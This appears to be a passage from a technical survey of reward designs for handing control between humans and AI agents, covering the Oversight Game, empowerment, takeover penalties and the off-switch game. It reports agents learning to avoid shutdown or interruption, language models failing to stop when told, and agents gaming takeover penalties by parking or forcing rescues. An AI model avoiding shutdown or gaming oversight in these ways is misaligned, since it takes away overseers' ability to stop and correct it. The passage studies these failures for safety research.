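### Lava in a gridworld

Overman and Bayati first tested their reward in Lavaland, a grid of 10 by 12 squares with dirt paths, grass and a goal worth 10. They trained a program to reach the goal efficiently and then put lava in three places on its route. The program's policy stayed the same, so without help it crossed all three.

The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know where the goal was. When the agent asked and the human oversaw, the system took a random action that avoided the lava. The human was therefore worse than the agent at the task overall, and better only at recognising danger. In the handover rule, the competence gap was positive near the lava and negative elsewhere, so the agent had to learn both whether and where to hand over control.

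The agent and the human learned separately over 5,000 rounds of training, with penalties of 50, 0.1 and 0.1, plus 0.05 per step to encourage them to finish. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds. The share of steps at which the players asked and oversaw fell from about half to 28.2%. They mostly intervened near danger and left the program alone elsewhere, and the program still reached the goal.

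An intervention rate of 28.2% is still high for a route with three hazards, perhaps partly because the corrections were poor. In the run that Overman and Bayati illustrate, a random correction moved the program to the left, its own policy moved it back to the right, and the players had to intervene again. A human who knew the way would probably have had to intervene less often.

In a second version, the agent had a penalty of 0.05 for asking and the human had a separate penalty of 0.5 for overseeing. The agent learned to ask at about 40% of steps and the human to oversee at about 32%, again with no violations. This means the agent asked and got no response at roughly 8% of steps or more. The result was much better than the weaker theorem's guarantee, which allowed the human to lose up to 200 points from a switch to playing.

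### Two language models, one in the human's role

The larger experiment used 144 scenarios based on ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use software such as email and payment services. In one scenario, a user hosting a party at 8 p.m. wants the assistant to open a smart lock for everyone invited by email. Two steps are risky. The assistant may let in the wrong people or give the guests permanent access because the user didn't say when the party ends. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a series of harmless and risky steps and estimated the chance of harm at each risky one.

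Asking and overseeing each deduct 3 points from the shared reward. In the party scenario, acting without oversight has an 80% chance of losing 40 points at the first risky step and a 75% chance at the second. Finishing adds 30 points, so an agent that never asks has an expected reward of 30 − 32 − 30 = −32. Constant oversight yields about −18 because the deductions add up on harmless steps. Oversight at only the two risky steps yields about 11 to 13 using the stated deductions. Overman and Bayati give 21, which appears to leave out some of the deductions and the chance that the human halts the task. Selective oversight is the best strategy under either figure.

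They trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 114 of the scenarios. One copy played the agent and the other played the human, and each learned separately from the shared reward. On the 30 scenarios held back for testing, the average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4.

An average like this could hide a poor safety record, because the models can also gain points by dropping needless checks. The rates at each kind of step are more informative:

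| | At the start | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks at risky steps | about 85% | 99.4% |
| "Human" oversees at risky steps | about 85% | 99.8% |
| Agent asks at harmless steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees at harmless steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |

A risky step is protected only if both models choose correctly. At the start of training, between 15% and 30% of risky steps were unprotected, depending on how often the two models' mistakes coincided. After training, at most 0.8% were. This is strong evidence that the models learned to protect risky steps as well as to save on charges. As a rough estimate, in a scenario like the party, the models would gain about 17 points by avoiding violations and 12 by dropping needless checks. In the worst of the ten runs, both models still chose correctly at about 98% of risky steps. Overman and Bayati describe these as the ten successful runs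 and don't say whether any others failed.

Overman and Bayati say they used a model in the human's role to find out whether separate learners could coordinate, and they leave tests with real people to future work. The simulated human and the agent had the same underlying model and nearly parallel instructions to be careful with risky or unclear steps. Two copies of one model are likely to agree about what looks risky, while a tired supervisor may not agree with either. The simulated human also only had to be good at choosing when to oversee, because the simulation supplied a safe outcome if both models chose correctly.

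Both experiments also started well above the threshold for learning to cooperate. At the first risky step of the party scenario, the expected harm is 32 and asking carries a penalty of 3, so asking is worthwhile if the human oversees more than about 9% of the time. The model in the human's role started at about 85%. In the gridworld, both players started at about 50%, although 0.2% would have been enough where harm was certain. The experiments therefore show that players who already cooperate fairly often can learn to do so reliably, but not what happens when the supervisor has stopped looking. If the "human" in the party scenario had started by always trusting, the training's random exploration would have made it oversee only about 5% of the time, too rarely for the agent to learn to ask at the first risky step.

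The tool-use training also credited each choice only with the reward from that same step. This worked because the penalty for a harmful action came immediately. If the benefit of a handover had come several steps later, the training would have penalized the agent for asking and given it no credit for the benefit.

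## Rewarding the agent for what the human becomes able to do

In the Oversight Game, a handover raised the shared reward mainly by preventing harm. Other designs reward the agent for what the human achieves, or for how much the human can do, so the agent can gain by letting the human act.

### Paying for the human's gain

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, worked with Honor of Kings, a five-against-five video game. Agents trained only to win can dominate play and spoil the game for their human teammates. The researchers illustrate this with an example in which only the agent can move an obstacle. It can clear its own path to a coin and take it, or clear the human's path and let the human take it. The team earns a reward of 1 either way, so the task reward gives the agent no reason to leave the coin to the human.

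The obvious fix is to add the human's reward to the agent's objective:

objective = expected task reward + α × expected human reward,

where α sets how much the human's reward counts. But the human's reward includes whatever the human would have earned anyway. Suppose one pilot lands 90% of the time without the agent's help and 92% with it, while another goes from 40% to 70%. If a landing is worth 100, the agent earns 90 for idling beside the good pilot and only 70 for helping the weaker one. Gao and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline and call the rest the *human gain*:

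gain(s, a) = E[human's reward after action a in state s] − V₀(s).

The agent now earns 0 for idling beside the good pilot, 2 for helping the good pilot and 30 for helping the weaker one.

The baseline V₀(s) is what the human can expect to achieve with the original agent, which may differ from what the human would achieve alone. Suppose a pilot lands 90% of the time alone but only 60% of the time with an original agent that interferes with the controls. A new agent earns a gain of 30 percentage points just by leaving the controls to the pilot. But an agent that interferes half as much, so that the pilot lands 75% of the time, still earns 15 points, although the pilot would do better without it.

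Subtracting the baseline matters less when the agent's partner and situation are fixed. Suppose a monster in the game is worth 10 to whoever takes it, the original agent competes for it and wins 75% of the time, and α is 2. The human's baseline is then 2.5.

| | Agent competes | Agent leaves the monster |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own reward | 7.5 | 0 |
| Plus twice the human's whole reward | 12.5 | 20 |
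| Plus twice the human's gain instead | 7.5 | 15 |

Leaving the monster is better by 7.5 under either rule because the baseline, like potential-based shaping, changes the value of both choices by the same amount.

### The game trials

Gao and colleagues compared three agents in simulated games, with a trained program in the human's place. One was the original agent, one used the human's whole reward, and one used the gain. Both new agents improved the program's results on four goals that players had chosen in a survey: a high performance score, taking part in fights, highlights such as double kills, and collecting resources. But the whole-reward agent followed its partner for the entire game, and its team won far less often than the original agent's. The gain agent's team won only slightly less often.

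The researchers attribute the difference to better credit for the agent's contribution. That can't be the full explanation, because the whole-reward agent also learned against a baseline, the human's expected reward with the agent as currently trained. With exact averages, changing a baseline that doesn't depend on the action doesn't change the direction of learning. The benefit must therefore come from learning with limited samples and estimated values. The result supports using the gain as a training method, but it doesn't show that the gain gives the agent a different incentive.

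Thirty experienced players, half in the top 1% of players and half in the top 30%, then played 20 matches each without knowing which kind of agent they had as teammates.

| | Top 1%, original agent | Top 1%, gain agent | Top 30%, original agent | Top 30%, gain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Performance score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
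| Share of fights joined | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |

With the gain agent, the weaker group did better on all four personal goals than the stronger group did with the original agent. Most players also preferred the gain agent. Assuming each agent played half the matches, teams won about 43% with the original agent and 38% with the gain agent. Chance could explain a gap of that size, but the win rate also dropped in the simulated games.

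In one match, the gain agent left a monster to a player who wanted it. In the same situation, the original agent competed for the monster and won it. This is a small example of an agent stepping aside because its reward made that worthwhile. Gao and colleagues also tried letting the agent help with the human's personal goals only when it estimated that the team's position was good enough. With a stricter threshold, the team won more often but the human got less help.

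### Influence over the future

The human-gain design requires a list of what the human wants. *Empowerment* needs no such list because it measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) turned empowerment into a reward for assistance and tested it with real people. They believe they were the first to do this successfully.

Suppose a person is standing near a doorway. If the agent blocks it, the person ends up in the same room whatever they do. If the agent clears it, the person can choose which room to end up in, and the agent doesn't need to know which one they want. In a similar example from Du and colleagues, a robot controls several doors and gains nothing by opening one that is too small for the person or that leads to a place they can already reach.

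Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure the influence of the human's action aᴴ in state s by

I(aᴴ; s⁺ | s) = E[log(P(s⁺ | s, aᴴ) / P(s⁺ | s))],

where s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The fraction compares the probability of that future given the human's action with its probability when the action is unknown. If the doorway is blocked, the action doesn't help predict the room, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If the doorway is clear and the person is equally likely to go or stay, knowing the action raises the probability of the correct room from 1/2 to 1. With logarithms to base 2, the influence is 1 bit.

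The agent's objective adds up this influence over time, with I₀ for the present step and I₁ for the next:

empowerment = E[I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + …]

If the person has one bit of influence at every step and γ is 0.9, the total is 10 bits. The agent keeps earning this reward after it has cleared the doorway and stepped back. If it carries the person through instead, it earns nothing while doing so, because the person's actions don't affect where they end up.

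The same reward discourages an agent from overriding the human's commands when they share the controls. If a pilot can steer left or right and the agent carries out every command, each command can carry 1 bit of influence. If the agent replaces half of the commands with random ones, the influence falls to 0.19 bits, and if it replaces all of them, the influence falls to 0. But this reward doesn't include the competence gap. A bad pilot's commands move the craft as much as a good pilot's, so bad flying lowers the reward only through consequences such as a crash that ends the pilot's influence.

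Du and colleagues define empowerment as the highest influence the person could have under any way of choosing actions. Myers and colleagues instead measure influence under the person's actual behaviour, which is easier to estimate, and call this *effective empowerment*. Oddly, this measure gives predictable people little influence. Someone who walks through a clear doorway 90% of the time has an influence of 0.47 bits, and someone who always walks through has none, because their action reveals nothing new. In the second case, the agent would get no more reward for clearing the doorway than for blocking it.

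### When influence brings reward

Myers and colleagues prove a link between effective empowerment and the human's reward. For γ close enough to 1,

√empowerment ≤ (β/e) × J,

where J is the human's expected reward averaged over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. β measures how strongly the human favours better actions, and e is about 2.718. If β is also 2.718, an empowerment of 0.04 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.2, and an empowerment of 0.16 guarantees at least 0.4. (The theorem uses natural logarithms, so these figures aren't in bits.)

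The theorem needs two assumptions:

- *Skill coverage*: the human's possible rewards are spread evenly over the states, so no state is more likely to be a goal than another.
- *Ergodicity*: every state remains possible at some later time.

The proof has two main steps. First, over a long enough horizon, the human's actions help predict the future only by revealing the human's goal, so empowerment can't exceed the information the actions carry about the goal. Second, that information is limited by how much reward is at stake, because a human who can gain little from any choice acts almost at random and reveals little about the goal.

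The assumptions exclude many ordinary tasks. For example, a pilot is much more likely to want to reach the landing pad than a random point in the air. The proof also requires that the distant future not depend on the present state, which fails if a crash is permanent. Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only a minimum for the average over possible goals. If the human already averages 0.5, raising that minimum from 0.2 to 0.4 may not help. An agent could also raise the average while blocking the human's actual goal.

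### Tests of empowerment

To estimate the reward, Myers and colleagues train two predictors of future states, only one of which is given the human's action. The agent gets more reward when that predictor does better than the other. They tested this method in a grid where the assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way. With two blocks, it eventually did about as well as AvE. On harder versions, with up to ten blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant acting at random.

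They also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate people played the human. The scores are for three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the human's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

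Effective empowerment did best in all three. The random assistant beat both learned rivals in the cramped room, so beating those rivals is weaker evidence than beating the random assistant. In one run in the coordination ring, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, following the human's choice even though it could have finished a dish sooner in a second, nearly full pot. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no real people, and warn that an agent able to restrict its own observations might exploit the reward.

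Du and colleagues did test real people, in Lunar Lander. Computing empowerment would have taken too long, so they simulated ten random flights from each state and used the spread of the final positions instead. The agent's reward was

task reward + c × spread.

Twenty people flew 50 episodes with an agent trained on this reward and 50 with one trained on the task reward alone. They landed 33% of the time with the first and 17% with the second. The first agent had learned to steady and slow the craft, which made it easier to steer.

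If c was too high, however, the agent overrode the pilot and hovered, because a landed craft has nowhere else to go and landing therefore ends the bonus. A reviewer had asked, in NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (*AvE*, 2020), whether the bonus would reward the agent for preventing the landing. The reviewer also described a smart wheelchair that might take its user through traffic instead of over a pedestrian crossing, because jaywalking has more possible outcomes. Full empowerment avoids the wheelchair problem in principle, since it doesn't count variation that the person's actions can't predict. The reviewer accepted most of the researchers' replies, partly because they added a successful grid test of the simplified measure, but the final paper still lists the hovering as a limitation.

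### Options and goals

Hovering is one example of a more general problem, which is that people often have to give up options to get what they want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of where to travel after having a child. An assistant that maximised the family's options might discourage them from having the child. Effective empowerment counts only the influence people exercise through their present behaviour, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Myers and colleagues still list the conflict with people's goals as perhaps the main risk.

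A person may also prefer to have the task done for them. Du and colleagues describe someone whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person, and either might be right depending on the situation. The players of Honor of Kings mostly wanted to act for themselves, and more of them chose a high personal score as a goal than chose winning. But people play games in order to act, so the players' preferences are weak evidence of what someone who just wants to get down a hallway would prefer.

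An agent that doesn't infer the person's goal can also be slower to help. In Du and colleagues' grid test, a simulated person was boxed in by blocks at the centre. When the assistant was rewarded for the person's empowerment, the person always reached the goal, in 4.8 steps on average. When the assistant instead inferred the goal from two candidates that included the true one, the person also always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. But when the true goal wasn't among the candidates, the success rate fell to 55%, because the assistant sometimes put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal is better when the candidates are few and correct, and suggest combining the two methods.

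### Helping one person at another's expense

Empowerment also leaves open whose influence the agent should increase. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves only one user. They define the bystander's loss as

loss = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant.

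The reference assistant acts at random. If the loss is positive, the trained assistant has *disempowered* the bystander. The paper proves that this happens when the harm from actions that help the user at the bystander's expense exceeds all offsetting gains, a result that is nearly true by definition.

For the experiments, the researchers generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer and serve the user's goal. The user and bystander were path-planning programs. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

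| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

If any drop counts as a loss, as the definition implies, an assistant that affected the bystander only by chance would score about 50%. Most of these rates are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm. At 27% and 31%, the bystander did at least as well as with the random assistant in most layouts, but the 96% rate is a clear effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment estimate already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it gave the assistant less reason to freeze the bystander.

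None of the assistants in the layouts with the largest losses was rewarded for harming anyone. One, which could push boxes but not pull them, parked on the bystander's goal and stayed there. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested this in 106 layouts where serving the user alone had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's influence rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The researchers chose to weight the two people equally, and the method doesn't determine whose influence should count for more.

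### Options that depend on the agent

All four studies measured assistance, and none measured handover. In the grids and Overcooked, the human and the agent move separately, so they have no shared control to pass. In Honor of Kings, the agent can leave a monster to the human but keeps control of its own character. Lunar Lander comes closest, since the person and the agent fly the same craft, but the agent always decided which command to execute. Du and colleagues didn't report how often the agent overrode people, but they asked participants whether it often overrode useful commands. Average agreement was 4.5 out of 7 with the empowerment reward and 5.35 without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

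None of the studies tested what people could do after the agent had left. The rewards depend on what the human can do with the agent present, which may differ from the human's unaided skill. If the door in the earlier example closed unless the agent held it open, the person would have 1 bit of influence at each step while the agent stayed and none once it left. An agent rewarded for that influence would let the person choose freely where to go, but would have an incentive to resist being switched off.

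## How a reward can teach an agent to avoid being switched off

An agent that earns reward only while it is running loses reward when a human stops it. Suppose it has ten steps left and can earn 1 on each. On the direct route, a human has a 0.5 chance of stopping it before it earns anything, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 = 5. A detour around the human uses up two steps, but the agent then earns 1 on each of the other eight, for a total of 8. An agent that learns by trial and error will therefore learn to take the detour, even if its reward function has no term for being stopped.

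To put this generally, let q be the chance that a human stops the agent on the direct route, V the reward it can still earn if nobody does, Z what it earns after a stop, and d the cost of the detour. The direct route is worth (1 − q)V + qZ and the detour V − d, so the detour is better when

q(V − Z) > d.

In the example, Z is 0 and 0.5 × 10 is more than 2, so the detour is worthwhile, as it would be at any chance of a stop above 0.2. If V were negative, the agent would gain from a stop and have a reason to cause one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes both points, stating that if shutdown means a return of 0, an agent has no incentive to avoid or cause it only when its expected future reward is exactly zero.

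The same condition applies to any handover after which the agent earns nothing. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a kill switch that may either freeze a system or let an operator take manual control. If the lander's agent earns 100 only for its own landings, succeeds 70% of the time, and faces a 0.5 chance that the pilot takes over, flying on normally is worth 35 to it. A manoeuvre that prevents the takeover but reduces its reward by 2 is worth 68. With joint credit and the pilot who lands 90% of the time, Z is again 85, so V − Z is negative and the agent has no reason to prevent the takeover.

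An agent has less reason to avoid a short takeover. If the human in the first example took control for three steps and then gave it back, the agent would lose only three steps of reward. Since 0.5 × 3 is less than 2, it would take the direct route. Heavy discounting also removes the incentive to avoid being stopped, because the agent loses reward on the detour before it gains any from avoiding the stop. With γ below about 0.72, the direct route is better even when the stop is permanent. Later designs address the incentive by making the agent uncertain about its goal or by making Z equal to V, but an ordinary task reward does neither.

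### An off switch in a grid

Leike and his co-authors built an early demonstration in a small grid representing a warehouse. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, in episodes of up to 100 steps. Its path runs through a corridor with an interruption tile. In half of the episodes, the tile holds the agent in place until the episode ends, and the agent keeps losing 1 point per step. A button off the direct path disables the interruption.

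*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the direct route as 8 steps and the route past the button as 12. An uninterrupted agent therefore earns 42 on the direct route and 38 on the other. An interrupted agent ends on −100, so the direct route averages −29, which is 67 points worse than pressing the button. Pressing the button would still be better if the agent lost no points while waiting. An interrupted agent would then end on 0, and the direct route would average 21, still below 38.

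In the paper's example, people interrupt the robot so that it doesn't collide with other warehouse workers. But the reward has no term for the workers, so the agent loses reward each time it is interrupted and gains none for avoiding an accident.

The researchers trained two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, with 20 runs per program, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow went straight down the corridor. A2C learns from the results of its own behaviour, including the interruptions. Rainbow is a form of Q-learning, which values a state by the best action available there.

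Rainbow's result also depended on which move it recorded when it was interrupted. On the interruption tile, the agent tries to go left, and the mechanism replaces this with a move up that leaves it where it is. If Rainbow records the move as "up", its estimate for "left" comes only from episodes in which going left worked. If it records the move it tried to make, going left appears to fail most of the time, which lowers the estimated value of the whole corridor. Leike and colleagues had to change their program so that it recorded the actual move.

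The grid shows that an ordinary agent can learn this behaviour from lost reward alone. It gives little evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because the designers put the button within reach and interrupted half of the episodes.

### Penalising human takeovers

Designers sometimes deliberately make Z negative by penalising the agent when a human takes over. They do this to save the human effort and to teach the agent to avoid whatever prompted the takeover. Unlike the penalties for overriding a human, this penalty depends on a decision the human makes.

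Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, used such a penalty to train a simulated car. In their method, HACO, a person sits with their hands on a steering wheel and takes over when they see danger coming. The agent gets no reward from the simulator. It learns Q-values that rank the human's action above the action it replaced, and maximises these minus the expected total of takeover penalties, with a small bonus for varied actions. The penalty for a takeover is

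C = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the agent's action and the human's, each drawn as an arrow with steering and pedal commands as its coordinates. The penalty is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Because the formula ignores their length, an agent that brakes lightly where the human brakes hard pays nothing.

HACO applies the penalty only at the first step of a takeover. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does the same, because the human's driving produces the later states and the agent shouldn't be penalised for them. *Res-HIL* (2026), which covers dexterous robot manipulation, instead spreads the penalty over the last few steps before a takeover, with the largest share on the final one. It also stops penalising takeovers after the first few in an episode,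 so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success.

Li and colleagues tested what happened when they changed the penalty:

| Penalty for a takeover | What the agent learned to do | Routes completed without the human |
|---|---|---|
| None | Drive straight at the edge of the road | 0% |
| 1 for every takeover | Stay at the starting point | 0% |
| 1 − cos θ | Drive to the destination | 83% |

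With no penalty, the agent sought handovers. Its Q-values covered the joint driving of human and agent, so it got credit for every rescue, and it could force a rescue by heading for the edge. With a flat penalty, the agent parked the car so that nobody had a reason to take over. The researchers attribute this to late human reactions. By the time a person takes over, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a flat penalty then punishes the correction. The cosine penalty is small in such cases because the human's and agent's actions are similar. Both failures come from single runs, so they are better evidence that such failures can happen than that they are typical.

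An agent can reduce its takeover penalties by driving better or by giving the human less cause to notice a problem. Testing the agent without the human can partly show which happened, which the number of takeovers can't. Li and colleagues ran their agent alone on 50 unseen road layouts. It completed 83% of the routes, compared with 98% for the human expert, so it had clearly learned to drive. But it also had 0.79 collisions per route, compared with the expert's 0.16. Some of these collisions may have come from dangers that the supervisor tended to miss during training, and others from ordinary mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the supervisor failed to act in a growing share of dangerous moments as training went on.

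*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a lander that learned to avoid intervention without getting any better at its task. A simulated supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The agent received a reward of −1 for each stop and 0 otherwise. An agent trained with RLIF, one of the methods in AGSA's driving test, learned to stay away from the ground, which ended the stops but meant that it never landed.

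How much an agent can learn from avoiding stops depends on what the supervisor objects to. If the supervisor stops every action except the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops. But when the supervisor objects only to one bad action in one state, a huge number of policies avoid all stops, and the penalty gives the agent no reason to pick a good one. Pronovost and colleagues addressed this by keeping the agent close to an earlier policy that could already do part of the task, and the craft landed when they did so. All their supervisors were simulated.

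### Staying one step short of the end

Rewarding an agent for preparing to stop can also keep it running. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, trace this to confusing reward with value. A state may have a high value because it leads to a good outcome, even if it is worth nothing in itself. If the designer rewards the agent for being in that state, the agent may earn the most reward by staying there.

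The example has three states. The first gives no reward, and the agent has a small chance of leaving it at each step, say 1 in 30. The second gives a reward of −1 and leads to the third, the goal, which gives, say, 20 and returns the agent to the start. A round trip takes 32 steps on average and earns 19, or 0.59 per step. Suppose the reward for the second state is mistakenly set to +1. A round trip then earns 21, or 0.66 per step, but staying in the second state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets −1 per step under the true reward, the worst result any policy can produce.

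To measure the confusion, Marklund and colleagues write the mistaken reward, apart from its scale, as

(1 − β) × reward + β × value.

Even a small β provably leads to this worst result if the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

A reward can teach an agent to avoid shutdown or a permanent handover because the agent can reach either only once. Suppose a designer gives the lander's agent a reward of 1 per step for holding the craft steady, ready for the pilot, and 20 when the pilot takes over for good. With 50 steps left, the agent earns 20 by handing over at once and 50 by holding the craft ready until time runs out. Potential-based shaping would avoid the problem because it gives the agent no reward for staying in the ready position.

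Designers can make this mistake when they add bonuses for progress. It can also come from learning a reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. People tend to prefer the clip that ends in a promising position, but the usual method treats their preference as a sign that the clip itself was rewarding. In the extreme case, where people compare single moves and choose according to where each leads, Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent with a learned reward, playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

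The paper offers an argument about shutdown but no experiment. Its theorem about small confusions covers only the three-state example, and the paper says its definition will probably be too strict for real rewards.

### Goals that training leaves open

Even a reward that is correct throughout training may not determine what the agent does in a new situation. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level may learn to reach the coin or to reach the end. Both goals fit its training equally well, but an agent that has learned to reach the end will run past a coin placed elsewhere.

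Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply this to shutdown. They treat goals as reward functions and consider all those under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The agent then reaches a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Neither the shutdown state nor any state reachable from the new one appeared in training, so the goals can assign these states any non-negative reward.

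Suppose that, under one goal, shutdown pays 5 and a certain room pays 2 per visit. The agent can return to the room, and after discounting, all its visits count as two. Shutting down is worth 5 and the room 4, so the agent shuts down. Now swap the two rewards. The room is worth 10 and shutdown 2, so the agent carries on. The swapped goal fits the training equally well, because training never reached either place. If there are n states like this room, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. The share of goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is therefore at least

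n/(n + 1),

or 90% when n is 9. A higher discount factor brings in more distant states. With γ = 0.9, a room that the agent first reaches at step 10, and can then stay in, counts as 3.9 visits. One that it first reaches at step 30 counts as fewer than one, so the argument doesn't cover it.

The theorem assumes that:

- the agent learns a goal during training, and training picks it at random from those that fit
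- the numbers of states and actions are finite, and no reward is negative
- the discount factor is high
- the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it saw in training

The percentage depends most on the assumption that the goal is chosen at random. The theorem gives a share of goals, but training may heavily favour some of them, in which case a 90% share is not a 90% probability. The proof also requires shutdown to be new to the agent. If a designer includes handovers in training and rewards them, swapping the handover reward with another can produce a goal that no longer fits the training. And because shutdown gives reward only once while other states can give it repeatedly, the setting already contains the lost-reward problem. Krakovna and Kramar present no experiments and say future work should test how likely their assumptions are to hold.

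### What tests of language models can show

Current language models sometimes fail to stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 63,000 tests of seven models, with non-compliance rates of 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% on three sets of computing tasks. The highest rate for any one model on a single set was 11.7%.

These rates don't show that a handover reward caused the behaviour, because the tests didn't vary the reward the models received for stopping during training. The instructions also made a large difference. Every model complied less often on at least one of the two task sets when it had no way to check who had sent the request, although its training was the same. Doubt about the sender is therefore a plausible cause of some refusals. The models' stated reasons included such doubts and unfinished work, but many responses included no reason. Biyani and colleagues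 caution that stated reasons don't establish a model's motivation.

Compliance can be just as misleading. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of the off-switch grid without explaining its tiles. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 on the hidden measure of safety, close to the 42 for walking straight to the goal, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. GPT-4.1-mini scored −46, probably because it failed to find the goal, not because it avoided interruption. An agent that pressed the button and reached the goal would score 38, while one that wandered for the full 50 steps would score −50.

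A better test of the cause would be to train copies of one agent that differ only in the reward they receive after a handover. If lost reward causes the avoidance, the copies that receive nothing should avoid handovers more when a stop is more likely and when more reward is still to come. A copy that receives as much after a handover as it would have by continuing should not take the detour.

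## The off-switch game: deferring because the goal is uncertain

Making an agent unsure whether its next action is good for the human can remove its incentive to avoid being stopped. A stop is then evidence that the action was bad. If the human stops the agent only when continuing would do harm, the agent loses nothing by allowing the stop.

### A reward that only the human knows

The idea builds on *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers the reward a person seems to be pursuing from their behaviour. It might observe someone making coffee every morning and conclude that they value coffee highly. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in using this method directly. If the agent adopts the inferred reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. Also, someone who makes coffee efficiently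 is a poor teacher, because an onlooker never learns where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

Their alternative, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), is a game in which the human and the agent both receive

R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ),

where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴬ are their actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The agent starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these as it observes the human. Because the reward is shared, the agent gains by learning and the human gains by teaching, without any separate reward for either.

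In a grid test, an efficient expert went to one high-reward spot and stayed there, so the agent learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstration designed to teach visited both high-reward spots, and the agent's estimate improved.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an agent can stay unsure of the human's goal if it assumes the human acts as though alone. Suppose one goal requires going left, while another is served equally well by left or right. If the agent starts with even odds and the human goes left, the probability of the first goal rises only to 2/3, however rational the human is. A human who knew the agent was watching could always go right when they had the second goal, so going left would show that they had the first.

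### Act, wait or switch off

The same group, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), reduced this to a single decision. The agent has an action in mind that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the agent has only probabilities for it. The agent can:

- act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- wait, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the agent off

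Suppose the lander's agent is about to land on the nearest pad. With probability 0.6 this is the pad the pilot wants, and landing there is worth 10. With probability 0.4 it is the wrong pad, and landing there is worth −10. Acting at once yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the agent waits, a rational pilot allows the landing when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −10. Waiting therefore yields

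0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The general proof is short. A rational human turns every U into the larger of U and 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. In each case max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average can't be below what the agent gets by acting or by switching itself off. The advantage of waiting is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

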